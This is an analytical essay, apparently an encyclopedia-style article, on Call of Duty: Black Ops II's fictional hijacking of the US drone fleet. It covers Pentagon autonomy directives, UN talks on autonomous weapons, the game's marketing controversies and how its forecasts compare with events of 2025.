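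*Unmanned* is a small browser game by Molleindustria, the studio name of Paolo Pedercini, who also criticised the films that promoted *Black Ops II*. The player controls a member of an American drone crew who wakes from a nightmare about Afghan villagers, shaves, drives to work, watches people thousands of miles away and may or may not kill a man planting a bomb. Then he goes home and plays shooting games with his son. Rath compared the game with an Air Force study in which 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress. The pilots blamed the stress mostly on long hours and changing shifts, and only 4% were at high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, so the game is more accurate about fatigue than about trauma.

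The son in *Unmanned* compares his father's job to playing with a cheat code, since nobody can shoot back. This raises the question, hardly addressed in *Black Ops II*, of whether governments that can fight with machines will go to war more readily. Rath thought drones already let President Obama kill terrorists abroad without declaring war or risking American lives. Singer told The Wall Street Journal that Congress had not formally declared war since 1942, that the country no longer had a draft, and that Americans had bought no war bonds in the previous ten years of fighting. In the game, by contrast, the United States is the victim of its own drones, and the writers show little interest in how often it had used them before.

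### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons addresses hijacking. On 21 November 2012, Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defence, signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09. It required designers to minimize failures that could lead to unintended attacks or to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". It listed possible causes of failure, including "enemy cyber attacks or infiltration into the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys". It also required protection against tampering, in proportion to the damage an outsider could do by taking control of a weapon.

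The directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It did not require a person to approve each attack, although Rath took it to mean that a human should always make that decision. The Pentagon could build an autonomous weapon if three senior officials approved it before development and again before deployment. Some weapons were exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships from sudden attack, provided they did not select people as targets. The Dragonfire hunts people and is used on the offensive, so it would have needed both approvals.

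One rule dealt with jamming. If a drone's operator normally picked its targets, the drone was not allowed to start picking its own when it lost contact. This would stop an enemy from making a drone attack targets no operator had picked by cutting its link, but it would not stop Menendez, who keeps the link intact and uses it to command the drones.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original 2012 version in January 2023. Scharre (2023), writing in *NOTEWORTHY*, described it as the first major update. He had led the working group that drafted the original, four years before he published his argument about shared flaws. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new text did not radically change the policy.

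The update went further on hijacking, though. It changed the phrase about loss of control to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", which also covers an enemy who disrupts a weapon without commanding it. The Pentagon now had to test weapons repeatedly against cyberattack, make any artificial intelligence in them resilient to spoofing, and keep monitoring them after deployment. The update dropped the rule about lost contact, but a drone that can switch to choosing its own targets still generally needs senior approval.

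One new requirement is that testers show, before deployment, that engineers can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but a hijacker like Menendez could also exploit a fast way to change the software of deployed weapons. The directive's security rules should protect against this. However, officials review one weapon system at a time, and neither version of the directive limits how many weapons may depend on the same command network.

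On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive again, within 90 days, and to review it every year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A hijacked drone would not do this, but the phrase describes a goal and does not specify a safeguard. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing. Less testing would leave more flaws for an attacker to find. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

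*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a rule closer to the game's plot. It would treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. A directive that covered only the drones could miss the command network, which Menendez breaks into.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 only to hold further discussions, aiming to develop new rules within two years. About 100 of them had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), and the agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 because Russia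 blocked formal negotiations.

The countries have not yet agreed on a text, so it is unclear whether any new rules will address hijacking. In 2019 they adopted non-binding principles for these talks. One was that a state developing such weapons should consider protection against hacking and false data, as well as the risk that terrorists might acquire them. A binding version would cover Menendez's plot better than a general demand for human control, but it would be hard to enforce. To check that a country's drones were secure, foreign inspectors would have to study how someone might break into them, and few governments would allow that.

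## How the scenario was promoted, used by defence analysts and compared with the real 2025

Activision began presenting the hijack as a real danger in May 2012, six months before the game came out. It released six short films in the style of a television documentary, with Singer and Oliver North as the main speakers. According to Shacknews' *Black Ops 2 documentary describes the future of war*, North worried less about someone who wanted to hijack a plane than about "a guy who wants to hijack all the planes". He also described a nightmare in which a hacker broke into the system that controlled satellites, drones and even missile launches, according to The World. In another film, a drone pilot says that anyone who can hack a bank can hack a drone, while the screen shows the Guy Fawkes mask worn by supporters of the hacker group Anonymous. The comparison is misleading because one stolen password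 can be enough to rob a bank customer but would not give anyone command of a drone.

Robert Kelly, a political scientist at Pusan National University in South Korea, accused Activision of exploiting Americans' fears after 9/11 to sell a game. On the academic blog Duck of Minerva, he objected that the films contradicted scholars such as Steven Pinker, who thought that wars were becoming rarer. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since weakened that objection, though a rise in ordinary wars does not make the scenario North feared more likely.

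Paolo Pedercini, the designer of *Unmanned*, used Singer's *Wired for War* as the main source for that game. In the book, Singer asks whether robots will make governments readier to use force, and who is responsible when an autonomous machine kills someone. Pedercini complained in Kotaku that the films do not even hint at these questions. In his view, they use Singer to tell viewers that the future has arrived and that robots may have dangerous bugs, and North to horrify them. He gave Activision some credit for connecting a shooter with real politics instead of insisting that it was only a game. But he thought the result looked like propaganda, and he saw no logical connection between the threat of hackers and the secret special forces that the films celebrated.

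Singer was still raising the difficult questions elsewhere. In a September 2012 interview quoted in *Warfare under the radar* (Shea, 2016), two months before the game's release, he said that the United States had carried out almost 350 drone strikes in Pakistan without a debate or vote in Congress. He also pointed to Libya, where the Obama administration had argued that a law limiting the president's power to wage war did not apply, because no American servicemen were in danger. Pedercini's charge therefore seems fair. The films used Singer's reputation and the part of his work that suited the plot.

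North attracted more anger than Singer. In the 1980s he had helped to secretly sell weapons to Iran and pass the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, and some of Kotaku's readers called him a traitor. Lamia told Kotaku that Treyarch had wanted a first-hand account of covert operations in that decade, and that someone who had met a historical figure could tell an artist how he looked and an animator how he moved. Lamia said the studio was not making a political statement or putting anyone on a pedestal.

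This was a good reason to ask North about Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian dictator, whom he had met and who appears in the game, but not to put North in a film about hacking in 2025. Lamia seems to have recognised the difference, because he added that the film was "an advertising piece" and had nothing to do with developing the game.

### Charlene

Another advertisement caused more lasting confusion. On 23 April 2012 the YouTube channel FPSRussia, whose host showed off weapons in a fake Russian accent, posted a video about a small quadcopter with a submachine gun. The host calls it Charlene and steers it with a tablet. It shoots at figures posed as people, then flies into a car and blows itself up. The video ends with thanks to the makers of Call of Duty for sponsoring it.

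Singer spoke of Charlene as a real machine. In Peck's *Since When Does Brookings Make Video Games?* (2012) he called it "our working armed quadcopter", and he later told Venables that Treyarch had built a working version. Most of those who wrote about the footage disagreed. Cenciotti (2012), in *Quadrotor killer drone with machine gun and self-destruct module*, reported that experts who had inspected the video thought it was fake. MCV's *Black Ops 2* said that it was fake, and the gun magazine Recoil, in *FPSRussia*, judged the drone to be computer-generated. MediaPost's *Dmitri Potapoff Tests A Quadrotor In Call Of Duty* noted that even the host admits the weapon does not exist yet. Singer was probably wrong, unless he meant a flying prop without a working gun.

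Singer also said that the video had impressed the Pentagon, and his account grew over time. In May 2012 he told Peck that a Pentagon office had started looking at Charlene and asking why it couldn't have one. In November he told Venables that the office had complained that a crazy Russian had a better drone than the entire Marine Corps, and had decided to get its own. Singer concluded that the game had brought forward the future it projected. In Brookings' *Drones, Warfare, Science Fiction and Cybercrime* (2013), he said that defence contractors were trying to make Charlene real.

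He did not name the office or a contractor in any of these interviews. Live Science and Popular Science repeated the story based on his account, and no official, contract or budget request has publicly confirmed it. Someone in the Pentagon may well have watched the video and asked the question without spending any money. But if the drone was computer-generated, the office was comparing the Marines' equipment with computer graphics.

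The story suited Singer's theory of how fiction affects technology. He told Venables that fiction gives inventors ideas and shapes what people expect of the future. An official who needs money from Congress can then explain a complicated project by comparing it to something in a film.

### The Atlantic Council fellowship

Steven Grundman, who had worked at the Pentagon in the 1990s, was a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In 2014 he watched his son play *Black Ops II* and was struck by its combination of familiar and new technologies, he told The Washington Post. That April he contacted Anthony, who had left Call of Duty about six months earlier and found it "flabbergasting" to hear from him.

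In May Anthony joined a panel at the Atlantic Council with the novelist David Brin and August Cole, a former journalist who wrote fiction about national security. According to Revor (2014), in *The art of war*, Grundman remarked that the game's team might have spent more time and money imagining future war than the Pentagon had. Anthony told the audience that a modern game took 500 people two years and cost $200 million. But most of such a budget pays for drawing, programming and testing, so it is a poor measure of how much thought went into the forecast.

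The Atlantic Council made Anthony a nonresident fellow on 22 September. The post was unpaid, and he was to contribute to the Art of Future Warfare project, which would look for insights about real conflict in fiction and games, according to the think tank's *Call of Duty Writer and Director Dave Anthony Named Nonresident Fellow* (2014). Grundman hoped it would shake up a field he thought had too many "linear thinkers", in the words of a Washington Post article preserved by News Sniffer. Anthony instead told AFP, in *Washington's experts recruit 'Call of Duty' creator* (2014), that experts and films had already predicted plenty of threats and that the government was failing to prepare for them.

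In a talk on 1 October, he said officials should list the likely attacks, treat each as if it had already happened, and work out what would have stopped it. According to the Atlantic Council's *The future of unknown conflict*, he believed many of the solutions would overlap, so one policy change might protect against several attacks.

Some of his examples did not help his case. According to Raw Story's *The military-entertainment complex* (2014), he showed a video in which Iran hacks an American drone and uses it against Americans. He also proposed stationing plainclothes soldiers in schools. He suggested that the government overcome public objections by copying the games industry, which markets a doubtful product so heavily that it can "essentially brainwash people into liking it".

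### Was the game evidence about the future?

Adam Elkus, a doctoral student in computational social science, criticised the appointment in *Why “Call of Duty” May Not Help Us Predict Future Wars* (War on the Rocks, 2014). He argued that other analysts who found the game's future convincing were admiring their own assumptions, presented more vividly. He listed its main ideas as a declining West and a rising East, a cyber catastrophe, a movement resembling Occupy or Anonymous, and drones out of control. These ideas were all common among defence analysts by 2014, and such analysts had advised the game's makers.

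Singer advised on the game, Cole directed the project that the game had inspired, and the two were already writing a novel together about a war between the United States and China. Their agreement about the future therefore could not count as independent confirmation.

Elkus also distinguished what is possible from what is probable. A government has limited money, so it needs to know how likely a threat is and what defending against it would cost, and it cannot learn either from a good plot. Anthony had cited films and television that seemed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001. Elkus pointed out that the danger in *Turbulence* comes from prisoners on a plane, and that the American government is behind the plot in *The Lone Gunmen*. An official who had taken either story seriously before 2001 would have prepared for the wrong attack.

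Elkus's own forecasting record is mixed. He doubted Anthony's suggestion that quantum computing would lead to an explosion in artificial intelligence, partly because AI had so often fallen short of expectations. The explosion has since happened, but with conventional chips rather than quantum computers.

Elizabeth Bartels, a professional wargame designer, was kinder to Anthony. In *A Wargamer’s Response to Dave Anthony*, published in War on the Rocks that October, she replied to his critics in general without naming Elkus. She defined a wargame as a simplified model of a problem in which people's decisions play a central part. Organisers often bring together experts from different fields and let them argue, much as Anthony had done when planning the game's story. Some exercises also ask participants to respond to a future crisis as if it were under way, then consider what they could do now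 to be better prepared.

Bartels wrote that an unusual idea must be understandable, compelling and defensible before it can influence policy. She thought Anthony had managed the first two but had not given enough evidence to make his conclusions defensible, so specialists could dismiss them as unoriginal or wrong. She hoped that wargamers would learn storytelling from him and that he would learn their methods of analysis.

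*Black Ops II* also can't be used to test a defence as a wargame can. Menendez uploads his virus whatever the player does, so playing the game can't show whether better security or a more divided fleet would have stopped him. Elkus wanted something closer to a wargame, and suggested that think tanks hire the rest of Treyarch's team to build special versions of the game in which officials could try out scenarios.

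A month later, Elkus (2014) praised the game's 1980s missions in *What Black Ops 2 Gets Right About America's Dirty Little Wars*. He still called its picture of future war "vacuous", but thought Anthony was far ahead of Washington's analysts on covert operations. In those missions the CIA relies on Noriega, who takes its money and then lets Menendez go. Elkus compared this with Pakistan, a supposed American ally that he accused of supporting insurgents who killed NATO troops and Afghans. He concluded that local allies have interests of their own and often betray a distant patron.

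North, rather than Singer, had advised on the part he admired. That part could also be compared with the historical record, which wasn't possible for the game's version of 2025 until that year arrived.

### The game's 2025 and the real one

Several writers have called the game prophetic. In 2024 Dulgarian found three themes in it that matched the present: rivalry between great powers, dependence on vulnerable technology, and information warfare. He conceded that the fictional and real situations differed in detail. Themes this broad could fit many futures, so the game's specific predictions are a better test of whether it was prophetic.

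| In the game | In the real 2025 | Visible in 2012? |
|---|---|---|
| China bans rare-earth exports | Partly: China required licences | Yes |
| A cold war between two blocs | Rivalry, but no equivalent of the SDC | Yes, though many analysts had other priorities |
| Small armed quadcopters | Yes, in huge numbers | Yes, as hobby aircraft and early weapons |
| An online movement of two billion | No | Only much smaller movements |
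| The seizure of the US drone fleet | No | Only as a fear |

On 4 April 2025 China restricted exports of seven of the 17 rare earths in retaliation for President Trump's tariffs, and players began posting screenshots of the game. IBTimes UK's *Gamers Claim 'Call of Duty'* (2025) calls the measure a ban but explains that exporters needed a licence, which could take weeks or months. Shipments still stopped or ran late. China announced wider controls in October, then suspended them after Trump met Xi Jinping.

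The game matches the real 2025 well on the weapon but poorly on the timing and cause. In the game, China imposes its ban after the 2018 cyberattack, so the ban is years old by 2025. The second Cold War is also well under way by 20 April 2025, the date of the raid in Myanmar according to a study of the game by the German research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2013). Asianet Newsable's *Gamers point to eerie parallels between Call of Duty Black Ops 2* (2025), published only days before that date, instead puts the start of the fictional conflict on 19 and 20 April.

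The idea also didn't require much foresight. China had held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat, so the game's writers were predicting a larger version of a recent event. They also expected China to keep its hold on the supply, and it partly did. Anthony had put China's share at over 95%. Asianet Newsable gives over 60% of world production and IBTimes UK more than 80%, but China still refined most of what other countries mined.

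Rivalry with China was the best of the political forecasts. Elkus was right that it was conventional by 2014, but Singer had proposed it to Treyarch about three years earlier. Singer and Cole (2025), in *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, recall that in 2012 most of Washington's national security specialists expected a future of fighting terrorists and insurgents. They have an interest in saying so, since their novel was about war with China. Singer was early but not alone, as the Obama administration had announced its pivot to the Pacific in 2011.

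The details of the scenario fit the real 2025 less well. Depending on the player's choices, Russia, Iran and India may join the SDC. As Dulgarian points out, Russia and China did grow closer, and Iran and North Korea supplied Russia's war in Ukraine. But they formed no single military alliance under Chinese command, and India stayed out of any such bloc.

The game's writers also failed to predict the war in Ukraine, the largest war of 2025. Elkus came closer in his 2014 article, where he jokingly proposed a game called *Russian Warfare*, in which the player is a doomed Ukrainian soldier under artillery fire. He said this future might be just as likely as the one in *Black Ops II*. He was extending a war that had already begun, much as Singer had extended existing trends. Elkus also listed drones among the clichés of defence analysis, but by 2025 small drones were causing most of the casualties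 in Ukraine, by many estimates.

The game's forecast was most accurate about armed quadcopters. Both armies in Ukraine used cheap quadcopters by the million, to drop grenades or to crash into soldiers and vehicles while carrying explosives. Few carried a gun like the Dragonfire's. The end of the Charlene video, in which the drone enters a car and explodes, was closer to the truth than the shooting. In 2012 The Mary Sue's *This Weaponized Quadrotor is Fake, But Cool Viral Marketing* called it ludicrous to load a large explosive into expensive military hardware. The objection was reasonable, but the drones became so cheap that armies could afford to lose one with every attack.

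People who followed the technology could foresee some of this. Singer told Peck that the editor of *Wired* had built his own version of the Raven drone for $1,000, and that thieves in Taiwan had used tiny robotic helicopters with cameras in a jewellery robbery. A reader of MediaPost's article commented that quadcopters able to lift such a weapon already cost only about $10,000. Fewer people expected drones to transform war. In Asia Times' *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), a columnist recalls making unpopular predictions about military technology in 2013 that have since come true.

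Black Ops II wrongly depicted the United States as the leader in drones in 2025, with a large fleet of them. In July 2025, the American defence secretary ordered the armed forces to catch up because their units lacked the small armed drones that modern war required.

No real movement matches Cordis Die's two billion followers, about a quarter of humanity. Social networks have that many users, but the users do not share a cause or obey a leader. The nearest real events of 2025 were the protests in Nepal and Madagascar, where young people organised online and brought down their governments within weeks. The protesters borrowed slogans and symbols across borders, but each movement had its own national grievances, and no single leader like Menendez directed them. The game's writers could draw on the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street, which had both taken place the year before its 2012 release.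 They imagined a larger movement and gave it a single commander, which Occupy and Anonymous had deliberately avoided having.

Nobody is known to have taken over the American drone fleet, or any other country's, in 2025 or since. Writers who find the game prophetic tend to obscure this. Asianet Newsable says that its drones and cyberattacks reflect "current global anxieties", but so do many stories that never come true. Dulgarian calls the attack a fantasy but still draws the lesson that cyberattacks are dangerous. An earlier article on USNI Blog compared Cordis Die with Iran's Revolutionary Guards and treated the plot as a warning about them, while admitting that the Guards had attempted nothing on this scale.

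Ukraine carried out the 2025 drone attack that most resembled the game's, using its own drones rather than hijacked ones. On 1 June it struck several air bases deep inside Russia with more than 100 small drones that its agents had smuggled close to the targets in lorries, and destroyed or damaged a number of long-range bombers. In the game, an American general explains that Menendez doesn't need weapons of his own because he has America's. By 2025 an attacker could build a fleet far more easily than steal one, since a basic attack drone cost a few hundred dollars.
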